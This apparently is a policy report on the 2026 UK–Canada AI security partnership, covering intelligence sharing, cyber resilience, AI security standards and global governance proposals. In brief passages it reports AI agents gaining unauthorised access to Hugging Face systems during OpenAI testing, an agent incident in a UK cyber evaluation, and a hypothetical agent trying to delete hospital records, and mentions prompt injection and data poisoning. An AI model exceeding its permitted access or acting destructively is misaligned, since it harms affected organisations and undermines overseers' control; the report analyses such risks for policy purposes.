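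The official deadlines don't help much. The NCSC still wants the highest-priority British systems to switch by the end of 2030, and Whitehouse stressed that this date is not optional. Canada wants high-priority systems to switch by 2031 and the rest by 2035, with faster action where the risks justify it. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what they found, are moving their own switch forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

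There may be good reasons for the gap. A technology company can change its systems faster than a health service, and Whitehouse said post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 per cent of British internet traffic. But a hospital's head of IT can't judge whether 2030 is soon enough without knowing what the weakness is.

Secrecy can also hide mistakes. If a government received a warning about a dangerous model and did nothing for six months, most MPs would be unable to find out. A developer could report a problem to an intelligence agency without telling its customers, on the grounds that it was sensitive. Both countries have bodies that review intelligence work in private, such as Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee and Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency. They could ask how many AI findings arrived through Five Eyes channels, how long officials took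 to act on each, and who else needed to know.

Dependence on the United States is harder to fix, because a closer link between Britain and Canada doesn't help when neither has the information. The leading American developers understandably told their own government first, but this gave American officials influence over what other countries learned and when. If relations worsened, or an American official was slow, Britain and Canada would both have to wait.

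The partnership does help with information that Britain produces itself. If the developer consents, the UK institute can tell Canada what it finds in its own tests without going through the United States. Canada can also ask developers to warn the Cyber Centre directly. Both routes would give the two countries some protection against a delay in Washington, though neither would replace American intelligence.

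On balance, the protected channel is worth having, because without it people would often not share the most dangerous findings at all. The governments could limit the damage to public scrutiny by setting a date to reconsider publishing each finding, since attackers gain little from an old report about a flaw that everyone has fixed.

### Britain's resilience measures

Britain announced several resilience measures the day before it renewed the partnership, although most of them were still plans.

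The most advanced of these is the use of frontier AI to defend government systems. The Cabinet Office said two pilots had helped officials find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities and detect possible threats. A scan can flag hundreds of weak points that no attacker could use, and the announcement doesn't say how many of the vulnerabilities were serious or how many an ordinary scan would have caught. Still, the pilots respond to the Five Eyes agencies' call in June to fix flaws faster, and the government plans to extend the programme.

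Ministers are considering near-miss reporting, along with changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Such reports could prevent harm elsewhere. Suppose an AI agent tries to delete a hospital's patient records and fails only because it lacks permission. The hospital has suffered no harm, so it has no obvious reason to tell anyone, but fifty other hospitals may be using the same agent, and a report could protect them.

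Such a scheme is difficult to design. If the definition is too broad, officials will receive too many reports of harmless errors. A hospital will also look for reasons not to report if regulators can punish it for what it reports. The government said in October that it would work out the details with parliamentarians, technical experts and the operators who would have to carry them out.

The NCSC and the UK institute are also studying how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The government expects that a major incident could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies it usually plans for. If an agent were running on servers in several countries, for instance, officials would need to know who could switch it off and whether doing so would also stop an essential service. The UK institute can draw on the incident involving agents that occurred during its own cyber evaluation.

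### Canada's equivalents

On 30 November 2026, the Canadian government disclosed that it had detected unauthorised activity in its networks over several weeks, apparently by attackers using AI-enabled tools (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Statement from the Office of the Chief Information Officer*, 2026). It warned that it might take some public websites and services offline while it installed security updates.

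Foreign Affairs Minister Anita Anand said the cyberattack on the Canadian government involved about 125,000 documents, according to Associated Press' *Canada Confirms Government Data Stolen in Cyberattack* (2026). The Irish Times' *Canada latest target in wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks* (2026) reported that the hackers had apparently used AI to break into a system that issues export permits for products including nuclear reactors. By 3 December, the Cyber Centre had found no other incident in which attackers compromised information, according to The Canadian Press' *Cybersecurity centre reports no new breaches from apparent attack on federal networks* (2026).

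The Canadian government said that many of the techniques and flaws were well known and that AI helped attackers find and use them faster. This fits the June warning. It also shows how hard the warning's advice is to follow, since the government had helped write it five months earlier.

Canada is ahead of Britain on legislation in one respect. In June 2026 its Parliament passed Bill C-8, which includes the Critical Cyber Systems Protection Act. The Act requires designated operators in finance, telecommunications, energy and transport to protect their critical computer systems, according to the Government of Canada (2026). The bill also empowered the government to compel action against threats to telecommunications.

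The telecommunications powers took effect immediately. Most of the operators' duties were to begin later, on dates the government would set, with many details left to regulations, as Osler's *Canada's Bill C-8* explains. Before it passed, the bill called for operators to report a cyber incident to CSE within 72 hours, a period that regulations could shorten, according to Mondaq's *Federal Bill C-8 signals coming change for Canadian cybersecurity*.

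| Subject | UK | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| AI in cyber defence | Two pilots; more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities found and fixed | Cyber Centre takes part in Project Glasswing |
| Law on essential services | AI-related changes to a bill under consideration (October 2026) | Act passed in June 2026; most operators' duties to start later |
| Reporting | Options under study for serious AI incidents and near misses | Cyber incidents to CSE within 72 hours, under the bill before it passed |
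| Incidents involving AI agents | NCSC and UK institute working on a response | No equivalent plan apparent |

### Which lessons could transfer

The results of the British pilots are probably the easiest information to share. Canadian officials would want to know which models worked, how many of the warnings were false and how long each repair took. They could apply the answers to their own networks without changing any law, and the November breach gives them a strong reason to try.

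Canada could tell Britain how the attackers got in, how long they went unnoticed and whether taking services offline helped. The British government had also suffered breaches, so the two countries could check whether the attackers used the same methods. The details may be too sensitive to publish while the investigation continues, so the Five Eyes channel would be a good way to share them. There is no public sign yet that the partnership has arranged such an exchange.

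Britain wants its rules to protect hospitals and utilities. The Canadian Act's four sectors do not include hospitals or water plants, and provinces and cities run most of these facilities, so Ottawa couldn't adopt the British rules without dealing with questions of provincial power. It could more easily pass on British technical advice and let the provinces decide how to use it.

The 72-hour reporting limit is worth reconsidering in both countries. The Cyber Centre says that defenders sometimes have only hours to respond, so a report on the third day may come too late to warn the next victim. But a very short deadline would make staff fill in forms while they were still trying to stop the attack. One solution would be a brief alert within a few hours, followed by the full report.

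The Canadian bill would also require operators to tell their regulator immediately about threats they identify in their supply chains, according to Mondaq. A faulty AI agent from an outside company might count as such a threat even before it did any damage. British officials could study how Canadian regulators interpret that duty before designing a separate scheme for near misses.

Neither country has much experience with serious incidents involving AI agents, so they have few lessons to exchange. They could learn together by rehearsing an incident. In a simple exercise, an agent would start to disrupt a company with offices in London and Toronto. Each government would have to find out what it was allowed to tell the company, what the other government knew and who could stop the agent.

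## Common standards for AI security

Companies would probably notice common standards more than any other part of the partnership, because they would have to prove only once, for both British and Canadian customers, that an AI system is secure. In October 2026 the two governments promised to work on interoperable standards, but they did not name a standard to start from or explain which dangers it should cover.

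### How a standard comes to matter

In May 2024 the British government asked for views on a plan to protect AI systems from attackers, and 80 per cent of respondents supported it. This led to the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), a voluntary code with 13 principles that range from training staff to disposing of old models. Officials meant the code to become the basis of an international technical standard, which is a published set of requirements that people can choose to follow.

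They took it to the France-based European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), whose committee on securing AI published its own version in April 2025. After a three-month approval procedure, ETSI adopted the text as a European standard on 8 December 2025. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and withdraw any conflicting national standards. The requirements changed very little during this process. For example, both the original and the final text require an organisation to re-run evaluations on any released model it intends to use.

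Someone then has to check whether a product conforms. The company can do this itself, but a cautious customer will prefer an independent assessor, and an accreditation body can vouch for the assessor's competence. ETSI's planned companion document on how to do these checks was still in development in January 2026, according to the trade body techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. Until assessors have a common method, one might accept evidence that another would reject.

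Even a finished standard has little effect until somebody with leverage asks for it. A hospital can write it into a contract, an insurer can charge more to organisations that don't follow it, and a parliament can refer to it in law. No law had done so in Estonia, where EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the national edition, lists no directive or regulation connected with the standard. The standard can also spread through supply chains. An organisation that follows it must investigate its outside providers and should make sure they follow it too, so one large buyer could lead dozens of suppliers to adopt it.

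### Who would repeat which checks

Two countries have identical standards if they adopt the same text. If their standards are only interoperable, the texts differ, and a company that meets one country's standard gets credit in the other only for the requirements that match. Under mutual recognition of test results, each country accepts tests done by the other's laboratories. For example, Canada would accept a British laboratory's test of a product against Canadian rules, even if Britain's own rules are quite different.

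Suppose a company sells the same document-summarising AI system to a British hospital for patient records and to a Canadian bank for loan files. The hospital asks for evidence that the system meets a British standard, and the bank asks for evidence that it meets a Canadian one.

| Check | Today | Identical standards | Interoperable standards | Mutual recognition of test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
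| Records of training data and design changes | Company writes two sets | Company writes one set | Company writes one set, with additions for Canada | Company writes two sets |
| Independent test of the system's defences | Two laboratories test it | Two laboratories test it, unless the bank accepts the British report | One full test, plus a short one for the differences | One laboratory tests it against both standards |
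| Buyer's own test before use | Both buyers | Both buyers | Both buyers | Both buyers |
| Patient privacy and banking rules | Company meets each separately | No change | No change | No change |

In an invented example, the British standard has 60 requirements and the Canadian one has 50, with 40 in common. Today assessors would make 110 checks, 40 of them repeats. Interoperable standards would reduce the total to 70. If Canada adopted the British text but the bank still insisted on its own assessor, the total would rise to 120. Mutual recognition alone would leave it at 110, but one laboratory could make all the checks, saving the company a second contract and a second round of visits. The company would save most if the countries combined identical standards with mutual recognition, because one laboratory would make 60 checks and both customers would accept them.

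Buyers' own tests should continue under any agreement. The hospital might connect the system to its patient database and the bank might connect it to customer accounts, so a flaw that is harmless at one could be serious at the other. ETSI requires organisations to test a system with the developer's help before using it, and to give it only the permissions it needs. A certificate from abroad cannot show that the hospital's IT department set those permissions correctly.

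In October 2026, the two governments said they want standards that "enable recognition" of good security practices, but they did not promise to accept each other's test results.

### Could the trade agreement cover AI?

Britain and Canada already have a procedure for accepting each other's test results on some goods, set out in a protocol to their trade agreement. They copied the protocol from Canada's deal with the European Union, which appears in Global Affairs Canada's *Text of the Comprehensive Economic and Trade Agreement*. OAS's *Canada-United Kingdom Trade Continuity Agreement (Canada-UK TCA)* shows that they adapted some of the wording after Brexit but left the product lists unchanged.

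The protocol applies to 11 categories of goods, including toys, machinery, boilers and recreational boats. None of them is software, so the protocol does not cover AI systems as such. A Canadian laboratory could in principle certify a doll containing a chatbot, but only against British rules for toys. Medical devices, which can include diagnostic AI, are on a second list of goods that the countries might add later.

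Adding AI to the first list would not help much at present. The protocol covers technical regulations, which are compulsory, while the British code and the ETSI standard are voluntary. The protocol also excludes specifications that a government body writes for its own purchases, so the requirements of a publicly run hospital would probably fall outside it. An AI system that customers use over the internet may not count as "goods" either.

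The protocol could still cover some AI products one day, but Britain or Canada would first have to make independent checks compulsory for them. When either country does this for a new category of goods, it must notify the other, and both must give "positive consideration" to adding the category. A government that refuses must give its reasons if the other asks.

It would also be slow. The trade agreement took effect in April 2021, but UKAS's *Trade Continuity Agreement Protocol between the United Kingdom and Canada* told British assessors to expect to apply in early 2024 for the first category that the two accreditation bodies chose to activate, equipment for explosive atmospheres. The CPTPP, a trade pact among mostly Pacific countries, does not offer a faster route. The UK government's *National treatment of conformity assessment bodies* lists nine countries where the pact obliges regulators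 to treat British assessors equally, and Canada is not one of them.

Medicines offer a more promising model. Under a separate protocol, Britain and Canada recognise each other's certificates of good manufacturing practice for drug factories, as the UK government's *Canada* (2022) explains. These certificates cover how a factory works, so inspectors don't have to return for every batch of pills. The two governments could do something similar for AI developers by certifying how a company builds, tests and updates its models.

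### What they have to build on

The two countries have agreed on the basics of protecting AI systems since November 2023, when the NCSC published guidelines for developing AI securely. The Canadian Cyber Centre was among the nineteen international partners that endorsed them. The British code builds on these guidelines, so Canada has already accepted much of the thinking behind the ETSI standard. The British government promised to update its code to mirror that standard, and in January 2026 techUK expected the update soon.

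ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, instead sets out how an organisation should manage its AI work, for example by assigning responsibilities, assessing risks and reviewing its own performance. An independent assessor can certify a company under it, but the certificate covers how the company manages AI and doesn't show that any particular model is secure. The accountants' body CPA Ontario recommended frameworks of this kind to the Canadian government in its paper *Canada's National AI Strategy*.

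Canada has several national AI standards, but they are mainly about subjects other than security. The best known sets out a process for governing automated decision systems and was written with small and medium organisations in mind. It dates from 31 December 2024, according to the Standards Council of Canada's *CAN/DGSI 101:2025* (2024), and the Digital Governance Standards Institute's *Work Program* lists it as under maintenance in 2026. Lexpert's *First-of-its-kind standard on AI and machine learning in research* describes another, which covers AI in research institutions. A third is about making AI accessible to people with disabilities and fair to everyone. A committee made up mostly of disabled people and members of other disadvantaged groups wrote it, according to Accessibility Standards Canada's *Canada releases world’s first standard on accessible and equitable AI*.

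This makes the promise of "interoperable" standards a little odd, because interoperability requires two standards and Canada doesn't appear to have a national one on AI security. It could write one and match it to the ETSI text, but adopting the ETSI text would be quicker and save companies more work. Canadian officials may not like adopting a document that began in the UK government, though their cyber agency endorsed the guidelines it is based on.

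According to the AI Governance Tracker, the Canadian government promised in its June strategy to renew funding for the Standards Council's AI programme, which is to support testing and certification. Aird & Berlis' *Canada's 2026 AI Strategy* reports that the government also plans a "Canada Trusted AI Certification" to help consumers recognise trustworthy products. If Ottawa sets the criteria for this label without consulting London, the company in the example could face a third set of checks.

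### Two meanings of "AI security"

ETSI treats AI security as "a subset of cybersecurity". Its standard is meant to prevent attacks such as inserting bad examples into a model's training data or hiding instructions in a document the model will read. The UK institute uses the term more broadly, to include misuse and loss of human control.

A model could meet every ETSI requirement and still be dangerous in this second sense. Its developer could guard the training data, hire independent testers to attack the system and fix every flaw they found, then sell access to a model that explains to any customer how to make a nerve agent. ETSI recommends that developers tell users which uses are prohibited, but it does not require developers to find out what the model could do for someone who ignores the prohibition.

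The two kinds of security overlap. A developer who protects a model from thieves also keeps its dangerous abilities away from them, and an AI agent with few permissions can do less damage if it stops following instructions. These measures limit the harm a dangerous model can do, but they don't show whether a model is dangerous. British officials recognised this difference when they wrote the code. The UK's *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI* presents the code as one part of a wider effort that includes a programme on frontier AI.

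The wording of Britain and Canada's October statement could refer to either kind of standard. "Broad uptake" of "practices" sounds like cyber security advice for thousands of ordinary organisations, since only a handful of companies make frontier models. But most of the statement is about frontier AI, and in 2024 the two governments promised to exchange information on standards for "the safety of advanced AI systems". Some of the UK institute's new funding is also for developing technical standards.

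The broader meaning fits the whole statement better, but the first results will probably be of the narrower kind, because officials already have a finished text for it. For dangerous capabilities, they have little more than the international network's incomplete first guide to automated testing. The governments may intend to deal with frontier models under the second half of the promise, which is to identify priorities for later international standards. If that is the plan, they should say so, because a minister could otherwise announce a new "AI security standard" and leave the public thinking that it covers biological weapons.

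### Can standards keep up with the models?

The usual objection to common standards is that they take years to develop, while models change in months. The British code's history supports this objection. More than 28 months passed between the first request for views and the deadline for national bodies to adopt the ETSI standard, and that was a fast case in which a government supplied the draft. A frontier testing standard on the same timetable would be of little use if it prescribed particular tasks. For example, a standard that required testers to use the UK institute's older simulated network would already be out of date, now that models can take over Zero Energy.

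Standards for processes and reporting go out of date more slowly. The requirement to re-run evaluations on a model before using it made sense for the models of January 2025 and still does. A rule that testers must record the model version, the number of attempts and the computing limit would also remain useful, since readers will need these facts however capable models become.

Process standards last longer partly because they demand less. Unless the standard also sets a limit on what is acceptable, a developer can follow the required process, record an alarming result and release the model anyway. Such a limit needs specific tests, which go out of date. Process standards can also fail to cover new technology. None of the ETSI requirements deals specifically with AI agents, although the general rules on permissions and monitoring apply to them.

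Certificates can also go out of date quickly. If an assessor approves a model in March and the developer updates it in April, the certificate no longer describes the current version, and under mutual recognition both countries would be relying on it. ETSI recommends new security tests after every major update. In January, it also published a specification for automated, continuous checks, arguing that one-off audits are no longer enough for systems that keep changing (ETSI, 2026).

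Britain and Canada could avoid much of the difficulty by agreeing a short standard that covers only the part that changes slowly, which is how to plan, record and report an evaluation. Their two institutes could then replace the tasks and limits as models improve, without going through the formal procedure. Companies would be less certain about what they must pass, but they already face that uncertainty when the UK institute builds a new test.

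### Joint work since the renewal

As of early December 2026, neither government appears to have announced joint British–Canadian work on standards. The most relevant development came from Paris on 9 November, when Canada and five other countries signed a declaration with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Canada's Cohere, and several civil society groups. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), they will set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by common technical standards. They want it to focus on loss of control and dangerous misuse, including cyber attacks and biological or chemical weapons. The October statement left this kind of standard vague. The signatories also agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standardised format and to create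 a shared public repository, which could hold testing tools and results.

Britain was not on the declaration's first list of signatories, though Burnham did join a call on AI that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, chaired the same day (Prime Minister's Office, *PM call with President Macron of France*, 2026). Britain also wants to take international AI standards to the G20 when it holds the presidency in 2027 (Libnanews, *Sécurité internationale de l’IA*, 2026). It may prefer to pursue them there. For now, Canada is left to work on frontier standards with France and the other signatories while it waits to learn what Britain wants from the bilateral promise. Britain could still sign the declaration, which would remove some of the confusion.

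## How the partnership fits into wider efforts to govern frontier AI

Britain and Canada renewed their partnership less than four weeks after Andy Burnham and Mark Carney held their first bilateral meeting. At the time, world leaders were arguing about whether any international body should oversee frontier AI. The two governments have similar aims but have mostly pursued them separately. Canada has signed joint declarations that Britain did not join, while Britain is preparing its own deal for 2027.

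### The weeks before the renewal

According to Anthony Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), public alarm had grown since the summer, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for strict limits on AI.

Burnham and Carney met on 16 September and agreed that governments and technology companies must work together on online safety and the risks of AI, according to Dominican Republic Post's *UK and Canada discuss AI risks and defence ties* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera report. The agreement was vague, and they also discussed defence. *Britanija i Kanada jačaju suradnju u umjetnoj inteligenciji i obrani* (2026), from the Croatian broadcaster HRT, gives more space to a proposed defence bank and to Canada's application to join a British-led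 military force.

Canada was looking for defence partners beyond the United States, with which it also had a trade dispute. The renewal fits that effort to depend less on the United States, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the UK and Canada began the partnership in 2024.

Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, discussed AI safety with other G20 countries on 18 September and with his G7 counterparts on 22 September. Between those discussions, Finland and Norway launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which Carney signed. Also on 22 September, Donald Trump and Burnham addressed the UN General Assembly within hours of each other and took opposite positions on global rules.

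The next day Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council. According to Aguirre's institute, they called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Britain and Canada addressed some of these points in October, but they did not promise to make incidents public.

### The Call for Control

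The leaders behind the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) made three demands:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. Qualified evaluators should get enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should work towards the same standards and tell each other about serious incidents. They should also help every part of the world to get scientific expertise and evaluations it can trust.
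- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an international institution. It could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds.

The leaders addressed the first demand to companies, although it sounds like a call for legislation. Developers could satisfy its wording without any new law by making testing mandatory in their own protocols, and they could drop that rule a year later.

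The second demand is the closest to what Britain and Canada promised each other three weeks later. They left out access for every region, understandably, since two rich countries with their own institutes can't solve that problem between themselves. The third is the most ambitious, though the leaders asked states only to "explore" an institution. The two governments used the same cautious verb in October for joint evaluations.

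Twenty-two people signed at the launch, including the president of the European Commission. They represented 20 countries and the Commission, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Published counts range from 20 to 22 countries. Canada and Australia were the only Five Eyes members to sign.

*Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed the call by 22 September. This is a serious weakness, because the companies that the leaders most want to test are mainly American and Chinese.

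Other leaders could still endorse the Call later, but Britain does not appear to have done so or to have explained why it stayed out. One plausible reason is Burnham's plan for the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. He told the General Assembly that he wanted Britain to be an "honest broker" and to draw up "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Signing the Call might have made it harder for Britain to bring in the Americans, because the text recommends exploring the kind of body they oppose.

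Fear of annoying Washington is a less convincing explanation on its own. Burnham appealed for global standards hours after Trump rejected them, and Canada and Australia are American allies too. Britain may have preferred its own project. *Burnham*, a report by the Norwegian news agency NTB, noted that Norway and Finland had already proposed something similar.

### Carney's technology stability board

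Carney compared AI with banking as early as June 2026, when an American export ban forced Anthropic to shut down two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. He said the shutdown showed the danger of depending on a few powerful models, and likened that dependence to the links between banks in the 2008 financial crisis, according to The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*.

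The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) reports that Mark Carney said in mid-September that a global "technology stability" body similar to the Financial Stability Board (FSB) would make sense. Carney chaired the FSB from 2011 to 2018.

The G20 set up the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009, after the financial crisis. It brings together the authorities responsible for financial stability in 24 countries and jurisdictions (FSB, 2026) and coordinates their work with that of international standard-setters. It can't fine a bank or pass a law, but each year it publishes a list of the banks whose failure would do the most damage to the world economy, and national regulators then make those banks hold extra capital.

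The Financial Stability Board (FSB) is an attractive model for AI because governments could start a similar body without a treaty. The United States and China are both FSB members, which shows that rivals can sit on such a body when they fear the same crisis.

The Canadian Press paraphrased Solomon as saying that the new board would "evaluate AI models for testing before they are released". This could mean that the board would test models itself, or only that it would decide which models need testing and leave the work to national institutes. Leaving the testing to national institutes would be closer to how the FSB works, since it relies on national authorities to supervise banks. If the board tested models itself, it would need expert testers, a lot of computing power and access to unreleased models, which few public bodies have.

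Neither Carney nor Solomon appears to have explained what would happen if a model failed. A bank regulator can order a bank to raise more capital, but the British and Canadian AI institutes appear to have no power to stop a release. Carney's comparison therefore works only if governments also give a domestic body the power to act.

Support for the board is hard to measure. Solomon raised it with his G7 counterparts, but none of their governments appears to have endorsed it by name. The leaders who signed the Call did agree to explore an international institution whose tasks would overlap with the board's, which suggests some sympathy for the idea. Burnham has talked about global principles and standards, but it isn't clear whether he also wants a new body to oversee them.

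The FSB itself has already become involved in AI. In a letter dated 31 August, its chair, Andrew Bailey, called on governments to make supporting safe and responsible model release a priority. The FSB said it was considering what it could do within its mandate (FSB, 2026). Bailey's most immediate concern was that frontier AI would increase the risk of cyber attacks. The FSB can press banks and their suppliers to prepare for such attacks, but its mandate is financial stability, so it is a poor substitute for a body that deals with biological weapons or loss of control.

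### Is Canada leading?

Reporters asked Solomon this question on 23 September, after he said Canada was "advocating alongside our partners". He pointed to domestic legislation, including proposed rules on AI chatbots, according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026). He also said Canada was taking a "very leading" role by investing C$150 million in Yoshua Bengio's efforts to build safer AI.

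The Canadian Press concluded in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) that Solomon had suggested Canada wasn't taking a leading role internationally. That was a fair reading of his answer but a little harsh on Canada, whose prime minister had just proposed a new global body and signed the Call.

The investment is 50% larger than the C$100 million that the Canadian government has promised its own AI safety institute since 2024. But funding domestic research does not lead other countries to accept common rules.

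### The American position

The United States held the G20 presidency in 2026 and used it to argue against new AI institutions. On 1 September, before a two-day meeting in North Carolina, a White House official said Washington would ask other members not to create any (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). The United States wanted to avoid setting up bodies that might write rules, rather than to propose different rules. Canada signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety.

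Trump went further at the UN three weeks later. He said the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, according to The Canadian Press.

The White House worries that restrictions could cause American companies to fall behind Chinese ones, Hits Radio reported. If an American company delays a model for six months of testing and a Chinese rival secretly doesn't, the delay may help the rival without making anyone safer. This risk is also a reason to create an institution that can check whether both sides comply, as the Call proposed. Without one, each government has to guess what the other's companies are doing, and has a reason to assume they aren't complying.

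Washington is much more willing to cooperate on security. *UK PM Andy Burnham Tells UN* (2026) reports that, in the speech where he called for global standards, Burnham said Britain was developing an AI defence partnership with the United States to protect critical national infrastructure. American agencies also signed the Five Eyes warning in June and still test models with the UK institute, though none of these efforts requires an American developer to change its plans.

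### What this means for Five Eyes

The UK–Canada partnership should be fairly easy for Washington to accept, since it creates no new institution and imposes nothing on American companies. British and Canadian officials can exchange warnings through Five Eyes channels while their leaders disagree with Trump about global rules. The cryptographic discovery was shared with Britain in December, less than three months after Trump's speech, which suggests that the disagreement had not closed those channels.

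The difficulty would begin if the information led to restrictions. Suppose the National Security Agency told Ottawa in confidence that an American model could disable power stations, and Canada then banned the model. The agency might share less the next time, particularly if the White House thought Canada had used American intelligence against an American company. Canadian officials would therefore be tempted to keep quiet about a known danger, or to wait until they could justify a ban with their own evidence. Independent British or Canadian tests would help because neither country would need American permission to act on the results, though they might still need the developer's permission to access the model.

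Canada also has to consider its place in the new British–American partnership. Burnham said the partnership covers infrastructure protection, which Canada also wants British information about. If Britain and the United States do the most useful work between themselves, Canada could hear about it late. They could avoid this by inviting Canada to join, but there is no public sign that they have done so.

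The export ban in June showed that Washington could cut other countries off by restricting the models themselves, without blocking an intelligence channel. Britain and Canada can't remove this dependence by cooperating with each other, because most of the models they want to test are American.

### What two countries can do alone

Britain and Canada can improve how they test AI systems and defend against them without waiting for anyone else, but controlling what companies build is much harder.

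| Aim | Can Britain and Canada do it alone? | Whose help would they need? |
|---|---|---|
| Check each other's testing methods | Yes | Nobody's, if they use a model anyone can download |
| Test a model before release | Only by consent at present | The developer's, and perhaps the US government's |
| Warn hospitals and utilities about a new danger | Yes, once they know about it | Often the developer's or an intelligence partner's |
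| Require testing of models sold in both countries | Yes, by passing laws | Other large markets', if companies threaten to leave |
| Require testing of every frontier model | No | The United States' and China's above all |
| Check that rival countries respect a shared limit | No | Every state with leading developers |

The Hugging Face incident, for example, began inside a test run by OpenAI, an American company, so British and Canadian officials had no obvious authority to demand better containment beforehand. Afterwards they could learn from it, secure their own testing environments and ask other developers what precautions they take. These steps would be useful, but a binding rule on how OpenAI runs tests in America would have to come from American lawmakers.

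Britain has more power over Google DeepMind than over other frontier AI companies. DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Parliament could regulate at least the work it does there. Its American parent might respond by moving sensitive research abroad, and ministers who want AI companies to invest in Britain would hesitate to risk that. Canada has Cohere, but Cohere is not a frontier company.

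The two countries could also require companies to pass an extra test before selling in their markets. Together they have around 110 million people, many of them wealthy, and a company might accept the test to keep selling to them, especially if the European Union demanded the same one. None of this would work well for a model like Kimi K3, because people can download it and run it on their own computers even if the developer has no office or customers in the country.

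Bailey wrote in his letter to the G20 that "AI will not respect national borders", according to Euronews' *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns* (2026). He wanted safe release to be a priority "on a global basis". A safe release in Britain and Canada would not protect a British bank from a criminal using the same model in a third country.

Larger groups include more countries, but their agreements are slower and vaguer because every new member can object to something. Agreements also depend on political will, which no change in membership can supply. Britain and Canada are close allies with similar views, yet they agreed only to explore joint evaluations, and they would need more political will to go further.

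### Building blocks or a substitute for rules?

Solomon said in Berlin in November that Canada's message was that "trusted partnerships are essential to building an innovative and secure AI future for all", according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships* (2026). On this view, countries that trust each other can begin work now and bring in others later. For example, two institutes might agree on how to report a test and then offer their method to the ten-member international network.

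The 2023 guidelines on secure AI are a precedent for this. Both countries backed them, and they led to the European standard. The example supports Solomon's view that informal cooperation can spread, but because the standard is still voluntary, the example doesn't show that cooperation leads to binding rules.

Aguirre thinks governments need to move to such rules immediately. He welcomed the calls for coordination at the UN but said the situation required "practical solutions". He wants every country to license AI systems before development and again before release. Companies would be liable for harm, and their executives would be criminally liable when the harm is significant. He also wants a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. Companies that can't meet basic safety requirements would lose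 access to the market.

He spoke before the renewal and didn't mention it, but his criticism applies to it. Ministers who can point to a new partnership when asked about AI safety may feel less pressure to pass a law. The worry is reasonable because neither Britain nor Canada had a dedicated AI law in September 2026.

Much of Aguirre's programme would not require a global agreement. Canada could make companies liable for harm to Canadians, and Britain could require licences for models sold to British customers. Both governments would have to accept that some companies might stay away. That would be especially awkward for the Canadian government, which wants far more Canadian businesses to use AI. A halt to recursive self-improvement would need wider agreement, because one country's ban would have little effect if the work continued elsewhere.

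There is little evidence so far that the partnership has displaced legislation. Ministers in both countries were already slow to regulate frontier AI before the renewal, and both governments are planning laws on related subjects. Better tests could make legislation easier to write, since lawmakers can't sensibly require companies to pass a test that nobody knows how to run. But the governments would have to decide to use the tests this way, and neither promised to do so in October.

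### Berlin and Paris

Britain is only one of Canada's partners. During Solomon's visit to Berlin, which ended on 3 November, he and Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, discussed expanding their countries' Sovereign Technology Alliance, which is intended to reduce dependence on foreign technology. They also discussed both countries' recent plans to invest in LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, and to support Cohere after its merger with the German company Aleph Alpha. Solomon met ministers from France and the Netherlands on the same trip.

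Canada's partnership with Germany includes money for named organisations, which the October renewal with Britain lacks, and focuses more on industry. The UK institute is the more obvious source of advice for Canadian officials on how to test a model for dangerous cyber abilities.

Six days later, Canada signed the Paris declaration. Britain was not on the first list of signatories to either the declaration or the Call. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that the declaration's signatories pledged to work on a common framework for evaluations and to share warnings about serious incidents.

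American companies signed an international declaration even though their president had rejected international control. This is encouraging, and it gives other governments a way to make progress without waiting for the United States. But voluntary standards can also suit companies because they may cost less to follow than a different law in every country, and because signing may help persuade politicians that laws are unnecessary. The pledge will be easier to judge when a company has to publish an embarrassing result or delay a profitable model.

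### Britain's G20 plan and the Miami summit

On 30 November Burnham set out more of his own plan, the "Manchester Compact". EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that it would call for people to be able to intervene in what advanced AI systems do, for companies to report incidents and for independent safety checks. These aims closely resemble the first two demands of the Call. The clearest omission in what he has described so far is a new international institution, the part Washington most dislikes.

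| Initiative | Main idea | Britain | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology stability board, September | Evaluate models before release | No apparent endorsement | Proposed it |
| Call for Control, 21 September | Testing, incident reports and perhaps an international institution | Not a launch signatory | Signed |
| Paris declaration, 9 November | Common framework for evaluating frontier models | Not on the first list | Signed |
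| Manchester Compact, 30 November | Human intervention, incident reporting and independent checks | Proposed it | No apparent position |

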